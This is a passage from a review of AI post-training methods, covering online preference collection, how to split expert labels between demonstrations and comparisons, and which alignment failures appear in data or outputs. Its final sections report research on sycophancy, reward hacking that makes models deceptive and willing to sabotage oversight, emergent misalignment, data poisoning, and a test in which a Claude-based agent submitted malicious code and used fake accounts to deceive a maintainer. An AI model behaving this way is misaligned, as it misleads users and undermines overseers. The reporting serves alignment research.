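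Despite these results, fully continuous collection is rare because it is difficult to run. Ziegler and colleagues found that one software bug could stop the whole process, and that a careless labeller's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. They recommended collecting labels in batches and retraining between batches, as Stiennon and colleagues later did. Lambert notes that Meta collected data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages, but adds that the need for fresh outputs is "not well documented".

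### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues compared four ways of collecting preferences. They started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model that had already been through SFT. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and collected one choice between two responses for each prompt they used.

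| Method | Which model writes the responses? | How is the pair chosen? | When does training happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | At random | After all the choices |
| Periodic | The latest version | At random | From scratch after every 25,600 choices, on all the data so far |
| Online | The current version | At random from 16 responses | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The current version | The most informative pair from 16 responses | After every 64 choices |

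The periodic method improves on offline collection, and shorter periods would improve it further. But each period requires retraining both models from scratch, which soon takes too much computing. The online method avoids this by making small updates to the existing models.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal. For each response, the signal is

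$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that this response beats the other one. A positive signal makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ is the "affirmative nudge".

Suppose $p$ is 0.6 for one response and therefore 0.4 for the other. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.1 and −0.1, which cancel out. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, they become +0.12 and −0.08, so on balance training slightly reinforces the kind of response the model already writes. This may help because making a bad response less likely doesn't specify what should replace it, and the replacement could be nonsense. The team also tried slower training and going back to a version from before the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

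The information-directed method also has to estimate how uncertain the reward model is. To do this, the team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which makes its own prediction. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the labels. With training, the networks' predictions become similar for familiar kinds of response, but the random parts keep them different for unfamiliar ones. Together the networks add less than 5% to the reward model's parameters.

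For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The system picks the pair for which the 100 predicted probabilities vary most. This is not necessarily the pair with predictions closest to 50%. If every network predicts 50%, the predictions don't vary, and a judgement of that pair will improve the networks little.

A simpler case with two equally credible networks shows the benefit. Suppose one gives response A a 90% chance of winning and the other gives it 30%. If the labeller chooses A, the first network's credibility rises from 50% to 75%. If both had predicted 60%, the same choice would leave them equally credible.

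One prompt was to classify a comment about getting water from food as positive or negative. The pair of outputs with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would be useless. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral."

Asghari and colleagues measured how often each trained model's responses beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed method matched offline training with 200,000. At two minutes a choice, that would cut the work from about 6,700 hours to under 670. Online updating and the method of selecting pairs both contributed substantially. Versions that trained the language model without a reward model improved on the offline method but were not competitive with the online one.

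### Where does the thousandfold figure come from?

The paper also projects that 1 million choices collected this way would match 1 billion collected offline. To get this figure, the team fitted each method's win rate after $n$ choices to the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of choices at which the model wins half the time, and $b$ sets how quickly its remaining losses shrink. Two methods have equal win rates when their values of $(n/a)^b$ are equal. The matching points, 20,000 information-directed choices with 200,000 offline and 1 million with 1 billion, imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method. A tenfold increase in its choices would then raise the win rate as much as a 150-fold increase in offline choices.

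The projection assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used. The curve is nearly flat there, so a small error in the win rate causes a large error in the estimated number of labels. For example, if $b$ were 0.1 and the win rate 70%, doubling the labels would raise the win rate by only 2 percentage points. The projection also assumes that both methods would eventually win every time, with no limit from over-optimization or model size. Unlike the measured tenfold saving, the thousandfold saving is therefore a guess about data that nobody is likely to collect.

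### Would experts give the same result?

These experiments used a reward model instead of people to choose between outputs. The reward model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. It calculated a probability for each pair, and the software drew a winner at random with that probability. The same reward model judged the final win rates. If it overrated confident answers, a language model that learned to sound confident would have scored better in the test. The faster method may only be faster at learning what the reward model scores highly, including its errors. Korbak and colleagues' use of Detoxify to both tag and grade text had the same flaw.

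The simulated choices also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the trained reward models assumed, but human choices are less orderly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency in two sets of human labels. When they left out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. With a tenth as many labels, such inconsistencies would have more influence unless experts produce far fewer of them.

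In most cases on Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as simulated ones, which gives a rough idea of the loss. If Google DeepMind's method lost half its efficiency and ordinary collection lost none, the saving would be fivefold, which is still large. But medical answers are much harder to judge than clips of a robot, so the loss could be greater for them.

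Timing would be a problem too. Ten experts would finish 64 comparisons in about 13 minutes, then wait while both models updated and wrote 1,024 new responses. This schedule might suit a small team in one office. A vendor that delivers labels weekly for six weeks, as in Lambert's example, could supply 30,000 comparisons in batches of 5,000, enough for about six versions of the model. With Google DeepMind's settings, the periodic method would retrain only once in that time. Nobody has measured how much of the tenfold saving would remain with batches of 5,000.

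### Which pairs should people compare?

Other researchers have reported smaller savings from choosing pairs carefully. Asghari and colleagues put the earlier gains at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that actively chosen data matched or beat ordinary datasets up to six times as large.

Melikidze and colleagues' two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, while Google DeepMind's method favours pairs whose outcome is uncertain. Which is better may depend on what the label is for. If the reward model already predicts with confidence that one response is much better, it has little to learn from the label, but the pair can still give the language model a clear example of what to do and what to avoid.

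Some plausible rules for choosing which responses to compare waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses methods that favour responses whose quality is uncertain but might be high. Suppose response A is good, B and C are equally bad, and the system doesn't yet know how either compares with A. Such a method may keep asking people to compare B with C, so it never learns that A is better. Always including a response from a fixed starting model can also fail, because the answer is obvious once the new responses are clearly better. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current model with one from the version just before it. They prove that this works efficiently in a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses.

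There is little evidence from human labellers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested its selection method on real-world preference datasets as well as synthetic data. Choosing from an existing dataset is easier than directing experts while a model trains, because the responses are already written and nobody has to wait. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among three reward models to choose clips for people to compare. But they used simulated labels when they tested this rule against random choice, and on some tasks the rule made performance worse.

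A team with 1,000 expert hours could settle the question for its own task by having the experts judge a few thousand random pairs and a few thousand chosen ones, then asking other experts to compare the models trained on each set. Until it has done so, a plan for 30,000 comparisons needs to include which model will write the responses and how the pairs will be chosen, because those decisions could make the labels several times more or less valuable.

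## Should experts write demonstrations or compare outputs?

Two studies divided a fixed number of labels between demonstrations and comparisons in different ways, and both found that a model usually does best with some of each. In mathematics, comparisons improve a model little if it hasn't been trained on any demonstrations, but a small share of demonstrations fixes this. With several thousand labels, many different splits give similar scores.

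Both studies counted labels, though, so the best split of an expert's hours can be very different.

### A thousand training runs

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in more than 1,000 runs. Each run covered one of four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions or solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of these, and comparisons made up the rest. The researchers trained the models on the demonstrations first, using SFT, and then on the comparisons, using DPO.

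Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, splits with more comparisons did better. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations. But in mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone. The general pattern was the same with KTO, a related method that can learn from single responses marked good or bad.

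The summarising task probably made comparisons look better than they are. Its demonstrations were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, while its comparisons came from labellers whom Stiennon and colleagues had trained and closely monitored. The test also limited how well demonstrations could do, because GPT-4o judged whether the model's summary was better than the Reddit user's, and a model that imitated Reddit users perfectly would win only half the time.

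### Why comparisons alone fail in mathematics

Moving a tenth of the budget or less from comparisons to demonstrations raised scores on school mathematics by 15 to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues call the failure of training on comparisons alone the cold-start problem.

| Training | Answer to the boots question | Average length on 50 problems, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | \$200, with no working | 289 |
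| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the \$5 and gets \$94 | 426 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Repeats a meaningless sum | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the right answer | 446 |

Much of this follows from the DPO loss, which depends only on how the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose a pretrained model answers with a bare number 98% of the time, a good worked solution 1% of the time and a faulty one 1% of the time. Experts compare good solutions with faulty ones, and DPO makes the good ones eight times as likely as the faulty ones. If bare numbers stay at 98%, good solutions rise only to 1.8%.

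Now suppose that demonstrations have already reduced bare numbers to 10%, with good and faulty solutions at 45% each. The same eightfold change raises good solutions to 80%. The comparisons produced the same change in both models, but the first model rarely wrote the kind of answer that the change affected.

The first case can also turn out worse, because DPO can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls further, as Lambert notes. If good solutions fell to 0.8% and faulty ones to 0.1%, the relative change would still be eightfold and the loss equally low, but the model would write fewer good solutions than before. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the lost probability moves to responses outside the training pairs. In the boots example, the model produced lines of repeated arithmetic. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that DPO cannot directly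 make a good response more likely if the pairs don't include it. SFT directly raises the probability of whatever the demonstration contains.

Mathematics scores improved slightly when Raghavendra and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to let DPO move the model further from its starting point. A model that has been through SFT already writes worked solutions, so DPO does not have to move it as far.

The experiment may have made the cold start look worse than it would be in practice, because the solutions in the mathematics comparisons came from a Llama model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. These solutions were unlike anything the untrained models would normally write. The budget for the comparison-only runs did not count those 1,000 demonstrations. Comparing the untrained model's own answers would have avoided the mismatch, but many of those pairs would have contained only two bare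 numbers.

Reinforcement learning on fresh responses has a cold start for a different reason. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, analyse a simple learner that earns a reward only if it gets every step of a task right. If it has probability $P$ of getting each of $T$ steps right, the chance of a reward is

$$P^T$$

If a task has six steps and the learner has a 50% chance of getting each one right, only one attempt in 64 earns a reward, so the learner has almost nothing to learn from. If demonstrations raise the chance per step to 90%, more than half of attempts succeed. The team saw the same pattern when it trained OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, on school mathematics. Rewards stayed near zero at first without SFT and rose sooner with it.

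### How exact does the split have to be?

Wang and colleagues ran similar experiments on the same four tasks. Their models had up to 14 billion parameters, and their budgets were mostly 15,000 examples or fewer. They used DPO for most runs and GRPO for others. In GRPO, the model wrote four responses to each prompt, an automatic grader scored them, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples, where results were noisy.

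They looked for every split that came close to the best one. If $r$ is the share of the budget that goes to demonstrations and $\mathcal{P}(r)$ is the trained model's score, the near-optimal region is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \left\{ r : \mathcal{P}(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} \mathcal{P}(r') \right\}$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the share of the best score that the developer is willing to give up.

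We can try this on figures from a biology experiment. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 20,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning to teach a model to predict what proteins do. A perfect score is 1.

| Share used for SFT | Score on species in the training data | Score on new species |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.771 | 0.795 |
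| 20% | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 25% | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| 40% | 0.917 | 0.936 |
| 50% | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| 60% | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| 80% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| 100% | 0.277 | 0.318 |

The best score on familiar species is 0.947. With a tolerance of 10%, any score of at least 0.852 is acceptable, so splits from 20% to 80% SFT qualify. With a tolerance of 5%, the range narrows to 20% to 60%. At 2%, the 50% split qualifies but the 40% split doesn't, which suggests that differences this small are partly chance. Both extremes fail at all three tolerances.

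Wang and colleagues found regions of similar width. At a 10% tolerance, the region covered between 55% and 75% of the range of possible splits for most tasks. It generally widened as models grew, partly because 10% of a higher score is a larger margin. When they instead used a fixed margin in points, based on the smallest model's score, the region for Llama models in mathematics narrowed as the models grew. At 8 billion parameters, it contained only one of the five splits tested.

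A wide near-optimal region can also mean that training made little difference. On helpfulness, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 before post-training and about 2.3 afterwards. With a 10% tolerance, any split that scored above 2.07 would count as near-optimal, even if it achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement.

A 10% tolerance on the score is far too large for safety. If the best split produces a model that responds safely 99% of the time, the formula also accepts a model that responds safely 89.1% of the time, which gives about eleven times as many unsafe responses. A developer should set the tolerance on the failure rate instead.

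### Finding a good split with a small model

The region found on a small model usually carried over to larger models in the same family, more reliably than the single best split did. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a pilot:

1. Train the smallest model in the family five times at the full budget, with demonstrations making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the examples.
2. Choose a tolerance between 5% and 10%.
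3. Find the splits within that tolerance and use the midpoint of their range for the large model.

They checked this against their existing runs on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On the larger model, the chosen split met the 5% tolerance in 94.3% of cases and the 10% tolerance in 97.1%.

Always choosing an even split was less reliable than carrying over splits from the small model. For helpfulness with Llama models, an even split met the 5% tolerance in 20% of cases, compared with 95% for carried-over splits. At the 10% tolerance, the figures were 70% and 100%. For instruction following with Qwen models, an even split met the 10% tolerance every time, but a developer can't know beforehand whether an even split will work this well for its task.

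In the team's example, the five small runs took about 100 minutes of GPU time, the same as one run of the 8-billion-parameter model. But the pilot doesn't save expert time, because testing both extremes requires a full budget of demonstrations and a full budget of comparisons, twice as many labels as the final run will use. For a budget of 10,000 examples, at 30 minutes a demonstration and two minutes a comparison, experts would spend about 5,300 hours labelling for the pilot.

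A team could run the pilot on labels from a language model instead of experts, but neither study tested whether the best split for machine labels is also the best for expert labels. A team could also run a smaller pilot, but below 5,000 examples the ranking of the splits can change from one budget to the next.

### How a small loss in score can waste most of the labels

In the first study, a good split of 5,000 examples matched a bad split of 20,000. In the second, most splits were about equally good. Both results can be true because extra labels raise scores slowly, so a small gain from a better split can match the gain from many more labels.

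Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance after fine-tuning follows a power law in the number of examples $n$:

$$S(n) = k\,n^b$$

Here $k$ sets the level of the score and $b$ sets how quickly it rises. Suppose $b$ is 0.05 and a good split scores 60 with 5,000 examples. With 20,000 examples it would score 64.3. A bad split that always scores 6.7% less would need 20,000 examples to reach 60. It would waste three quarters of the labels, even though its score is within 10% of the good split's.

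In general, losing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the score is equivalent to dividing the amount of data by $(1-\varepsilon)^{-1/b}$. The table shows how many times as much data a bad split would need to match the score of a good one.

| Loss in score | $b = 0.2$ (steep curve) | $b = 0.1$ | $b = 0.05$ (flat curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 |

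The split therefore matters fairly little to a developer that already has its labels, since the best one would raise the score by only a few percent. It matters much more if the developer still has to pay for them. Based on the pilot's timings, the 5,000 well-split examples would take 750 expert hours, while the 20,000 badly split ones would take about 7,700 because most of them are demonstrations.

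The studies' scoring methods may explain some of the remaining difference in their results. Wang and colleagues scored summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary, while Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two summaries. An accurate summary and an inaccurate one can share equally many words with the reference, so the overlap score may have hidden real differences between splits.

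### When a demonstration costs more

Both teams also tested unequal prices for demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues varied the price of a demonstration from a fifth to ten times the price of a comparison. At most of these prices, it was still best to buy some demonstrations first, then spend more on comparisons. Spending more on demonstrations than on comparisons was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper.

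Wang and colleagues tested demonstrations at one, two, five and ten times the price of a comparison, in mathematics and summarising. The region of near-optimal splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. When a comparison cost twice as much as a demonstration, the region for mathematics shrank to a single split in the 1-billion-parameter model and to a quarter of the range, at a 10% tolerance, in the 8-billion-parameter model.

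The gap between demonstrations and comparisons can be larger in expert time than in any of these prices. A 30-minute demonstration takes fifteen times as long as a two-minute comparison. For harder work, a four-hour demonstration takes eight times as long as a half-hour comparison. The next table uses the shorter timings to show how 1,000 hours divide between the two when demonstrations make up a given share of the examples.

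| Demonstrations as a share of examples | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Share of hours spent on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 263 | 26,053 | 13% |
| 10% | 1,250 | 11,250 | 63% |
| 25% | 1,667 | 5,000 | 83% |
| 50% | 1,875 | 1,875 | 94% |

A team that copied the 25% split from the equal-price experiments would spend five sixths of its time writing demonstrations. The advice to use only demonstrations below 1,000 examples also changes when the limit is time. Writing 500 demonstrations would take 250 hours, and in the same time experts could write 400 demonstrations and make 1,500 comparisons. Each demonstration given up makes time for 15 comparisons, which is a much better exchange than the one-for-one swap on which the advice was based.

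Mistakes in demonstrations are another reason to rely less on them. In Patel and colleagues' mathematical model, the best split of compute shifted towards reinforcement learning as errors in the SFT labels increased. The model leaves out the cost of labels, so its results don't directly apply to dividing expert hours.

### How much of this applies to alignment?

Only one of the four tasks, helpfulness, comes close to alignment. None of the tests measured whether a model deceives people, admits its mistakes or behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is checking.

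The helpfulness experiments also involved no expert writing. Raghavendra and colleagues started with a public collection of rated responses, and Wang and colleagues largely reused their data. The highest-rated response to each prompt served as a demonstration, and the highest- and lowest-rated responses formed a comparison. Each demonstration was therefore only as good as the best existing response. Experts can write demonstrations of behaviour that no existing response contains, which is probably the main advantage of expert-written demonstrations for alignment.

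GPT-4o wrote the mathematics demonstrations and scored the solutions used in the comparisons. The instruction-following data was also synthetic. These experiments compare two ways of training on labels but give little evidence about how good experts' labels would be.

Both teams also tested their models on the kind of task they had trained them for. Fesser and colleagues show how misleading such tests can be. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick which of five genes was the best drug target for a disease. They trained each version for eight passes through the data, split differently between SFT and reinforcement learning. The table shows three of these versions.

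| Passes of SFT, then reinforcement learning | Correct on diseases in the training data | Correct on a new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 8, then 0 | 86% | 57% |
| 1, then 7 | 82% | 78% |
| 0, then 8 | 72% | 66% |

A developer that tested only familiar diseases would choose SFT alone and get the worst of these three results on the new disease. This experiment varied training passes rather than labels, and its reinforcement learning relied on questions with known answers. Still, alignment matters most in situations that the training data didn't cover, so a developer should test such situations before deciding how to split expert time.

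The DPO experiments used fixed sets of comparisons, but the Google DeepMind experiment suggested that a well-chosen pair of newly generated outputs can be as useful as several ordinary pairs. If that holds for expert labels, it would strengthen the case for comparisons once the model has enough demonstrations to start from.

Neither study let the developer use labels for pretraining data. The nearest precedent is *Pre-train or Annotate?* (Bai, Ritter and Xu, 2021), which studied how to divide money between labels and pretraining compute. The researchers wanted a system to find the names of things such as chemicals and equipment in descriptions of laboratory procedures. They could spend their whole budget on paying students \$13 an hour to label sentences, or first spend \$620 on pretraining a small model, ProcBERT, on unlabelled procedures and spend the rest on labels.

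With \$700, spending everything on labels and using a free general-purpose model worked best. With \$1,500 or more, pretraining ProcBERT first gave better results at finding names in every available comparison, though the gains were small. In one \$1,500 comparison, ProcBERT scored 94.7 with 1,466 labelled sentences, and the best free model scored 94.1 with 2,500. The break-even point was between about \$775 and \$1,395, depending on the type of text and on whether the team already had labels from a related field.

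At the break-even point, ProcBERT was better at recognising names that had not appeared in the labelled sentences, while the free model was better at recognising those that had. Bai and colleagues suggest that labels should first cover the common cases, after which pretraining helps more with the rare ones.

The choice between spending on pretraining and spending on labelling depends partly on the price of labour. The \$620 spent on pretraining ProcBERT would have paid for 48 hours of student labelling, but only about seven hours of an expert's time at \$90 an hour. Higher labour costs therefore make extra pretraining relatively cheaper, although pretraining a current large model costs far more than \$620. To collect the pretraining text, the team trained a classifier to find procedures in scientific articles and used an existing tool to extract them from patents. The study didn't vary the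 amount of human effort spent on this step, so it doesn't show whether an hour spent judging pretraining data would help more than an hour spent on demonstrations or comparisons.

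## Which failures can reviewers see only in data, or only in outputs?

Bad behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers is easier to find in the training data than in the model's outputs. Sycophancy, cheating on tests and misconduct that spreads beyond a narrow training task mostly show up in the outputs. Some faults escape both kinds of reviewer, because a wrong answer can be persuasive and a harmless-looking document can teach bad behaviour.

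### The argument for judging data

In *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025), Roger Dearnaley goes further than in his hopeful 2023 forum post about tagging, described earlier, and argues that developers should stop using reinforcement learning for alignment. His main reason is that a scoring mistake does more damage in reinforcement learning than in next-token prediction.

If one in 1,000 of a model's responses is bad but outscores every good one, software that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of picking a bad one. By contrast, a model that learns to predict text in which one passage in 1,000 is bad should write a bad passage about one time in 1,000.

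A corpus classifier only has to be accurate on the documents in the corpus, whereas a reward model has to be accurate on anything the language model might write during training. The developer can also check a sample of the corpus in advance. Dearnaley thinks a reliable reward model would take a rater much smarter than the model it rates, which nobody has for the most capable models. He considers offline reinforcement learning less risky, because only scoring errors on the fixed text can affect training, but he would still rather use conditional pretraining.

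One commenter objected that reinforcement learning only strengthens responses the model already writes, and that the model doesn't normally see its score or plan to raise it. That is true, but the 63% figure doesn't depend on planning. Dearnaley replied that human text contains plenty of deceit and power-seeking for training to strengthen.

The argument's evidence is a bigger weakness. Dearnaley relies on the papers by Korbak and colleagues and Maini and colleagues, which compared changes in pretraining with fine-tuning. He acknowledges that Maini and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and Korbak and colleagues left out their own attempt at it. Anyone who publishes web pages can also try to disguise harmful text from corpus classifiers.

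### Does 99% good text give 99% good behaviour?

Dearnaley expects a capable model trained on text that is 99% good to behave well about 99% of the time, "at least inside the training distribution", meaning in situations like those in the text. The mathematical basis for this is that next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text.

However, the match applies to each context separately. Suppose 1% of replies in a corpus are abusive. Half of the abusive replies follow an insult, but only 1% of the civil ones do. After an insult, the share of abusive replies is

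$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 34\%$$

A model that copied this corpus perfectly would therefore respond abusively to a third of insults. Users choose the prompts, so the corpus average is a poor guide to what they will see. Tags reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, as the earlier experiments showed.

If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad, it avoids bad actions entirely only 37% of the time. Dearnaley expects developers to combine several models through voting and cross-checks, and thinks that even 90% reliability would be enough to build on. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. But three copies of one model may fail on the same prompts, in which case voting doesn't help.

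Small amounts of bad data can also have large effects, as the 2% of conflicting examples did in Baines and colleagues' trading experiment. When a commenter raised deliberate data poisoning, Dearnaley said he hadn't known that attackers could exploit training this way and asked for sources.

The best test of whether training on text about well-behaved AI systems produces well-behaved agents is OpenAI's experiment with a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which AI systems behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, without any safety training.

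On multiple-choice questions similar to the scenarios in the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On five of seven chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly. On another, about difficult trade-offs involving human well-being, the copy trained on bad documents did better. On tests of agents, which included secret rule-breaking and impossible coding problems, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

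OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good conduct later. The team used only 340 million tokens of these documents, so a larger or more varied set might work better. For now, the evidence best supports Dearnaley's expectation in situations close to the training text. He accepts that no model extrapolates perfectly, and suggests including many stories in which an AI is cautious in unfamiliar situations.

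### What if strong abilities need reinforcement learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that developers may need reinforcement learning to make models highly capable, whatever its risks for alignment. His example was an AI that invents a new kind of business, founds the company and grows it to \$1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Nobody can collect examples of an idea no one has had yet. If only reinforcement learning can produce such an AI, developers who follow advice to avoid it cannot build one.

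Dearnaley's first answer was to turn the rater into a classifier that marks recorded attempts as good enough or not. The developer would then use the marks as tags in conditional pretraining. He claims this would work as well as reinforcement learning and be more predictable. The method still requires recordings of successful attempts, which was Byrnes's objection. Dearnaley conceded that some things are easier with reinforcement learning and said his main concern was its use for alignment.

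Dearnaley's later answer, in *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, is to use next-token prediction to make good conduct the model's most likely behaviour before reinforcement learning starts. Next-token prediction gives the model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning may give one score for a whole response. Without this earlier training, reinforcement learning might strengthen a tendency to fake good behaviour, which would be hard to remove later.

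Some evidence supports this concern about the starting point. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the one with it. In a similar comparison using SFT on GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning.

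The early benefits of alignment documents may still fade. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how well their effects survive reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning influenced results on its chat and agent tests more than the documents did. This influence was often good. Scores improved on every chat test except one about blackmail, even though the training contained no safety material.

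### Faults that come from feedback

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some forms of sycophancy grew stronger after RLHF. The earlier researchers suspected that people's preference labels favoured agreeable answers, but they did not establish how much of the increase came from the reward model and how much from the training method.

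The mathematics of RLHF shows how a slight bias could grow. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing answer with probability $p$, the reward model learns this exactly, and training reaches the best balance between reward and staying close to the starting model $\pi_{ref}$. Then

$$\frac{\pi(\text{agree})}{\pi(\text{disagree})} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{ref}(\text{disagree})} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

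where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{ref}$. If the starting model agrees half the time, $p$ is 55% and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model agrees 88% of the time. A model trained to predict text in which 55% of answers agree would agree 55% of the time. DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, so avoiding a separate reward model would not remove the effect.

An expert who reads one such comparison may find the labeller's choice reasonable. The bias appears only when someone counts the choices across many prompts where the user is wrong, or tests the trained model on such prompts. Demonstrations can also teach sycophancy. Another commenter on Dearnaley's post pointed out that training on answers people like could teach flattery just as RLHF does.

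Reward hacking is harder to find in advance because the tasks can look ordinary. Reviewers may not be able to tell from a coding problem and its automatic tests that the model will learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though it didn't cause broad misalignment.

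In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, warned in his Hinton Lectures that AI systems are learning to game their grading. Training rewards a high score, which a model may get without doing what people intended. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

His example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. The incident shows an agent deceiving someone to complete a task, but it doesn't establish that the agent learned to do so by gaming a reward model.

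The incident shows why reviewers need to watch what a model does. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's replay of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the same model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful.

### When narrow training spreads

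Training a model on bad answers in one subject can make it misbehave in others, which is the emergent misalignment mentioned earlier. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Models fine-tuned on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while those fine-tuned on the correct answers did not. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

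An expert who read the car advice would probably notice that it was wrong, but would have little reason to expect the model to suggest bank robbery. The reinforcement learning version of the experiment had no bad answers to read beforehand. The researchers gave the model only questions and a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the misconduct still spread.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, by Soligo et al. (2026), offers an explanation. A model can learn to misbehave in only one subject, but general misbehaviour gives a lower training loss and is more stable. The researchers had to add a KL penalty to the training to get the narrow version.

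The same material can have different effects depending on how it is presented. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an earlier study in which training on insecure code caused broad misalignment, but training on insecure code presented as educational did not. A reviewer who judged only whether the code was safe would have given both datasets the same label.

The misconduct is usually easy to find in outputs if reviewers ask about more than the training subject. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, an open model, initially gave aligned responses more than 95% of the time. After it was fine-tuned on bad advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its responses were misaligned. The rate varied greatly across the 44 test questions and was generally highest for questions about safety and harm. An expert who spent two minutes on each response could judge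 ten responses to every question in about 15 hours.

Repairing the damage can be quick too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Writing those examples would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. But the repair may hide part of the problem. A 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues summarise in the paper discussed next, found that later harmless fine-tuning can leave a model that passes general tests but still misbehaves on prompts resembling the original bad data.

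### Harmless text that teaches bad conduct

Training data can cause misalignment even when it contains nothing harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to nonsensical. After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst.

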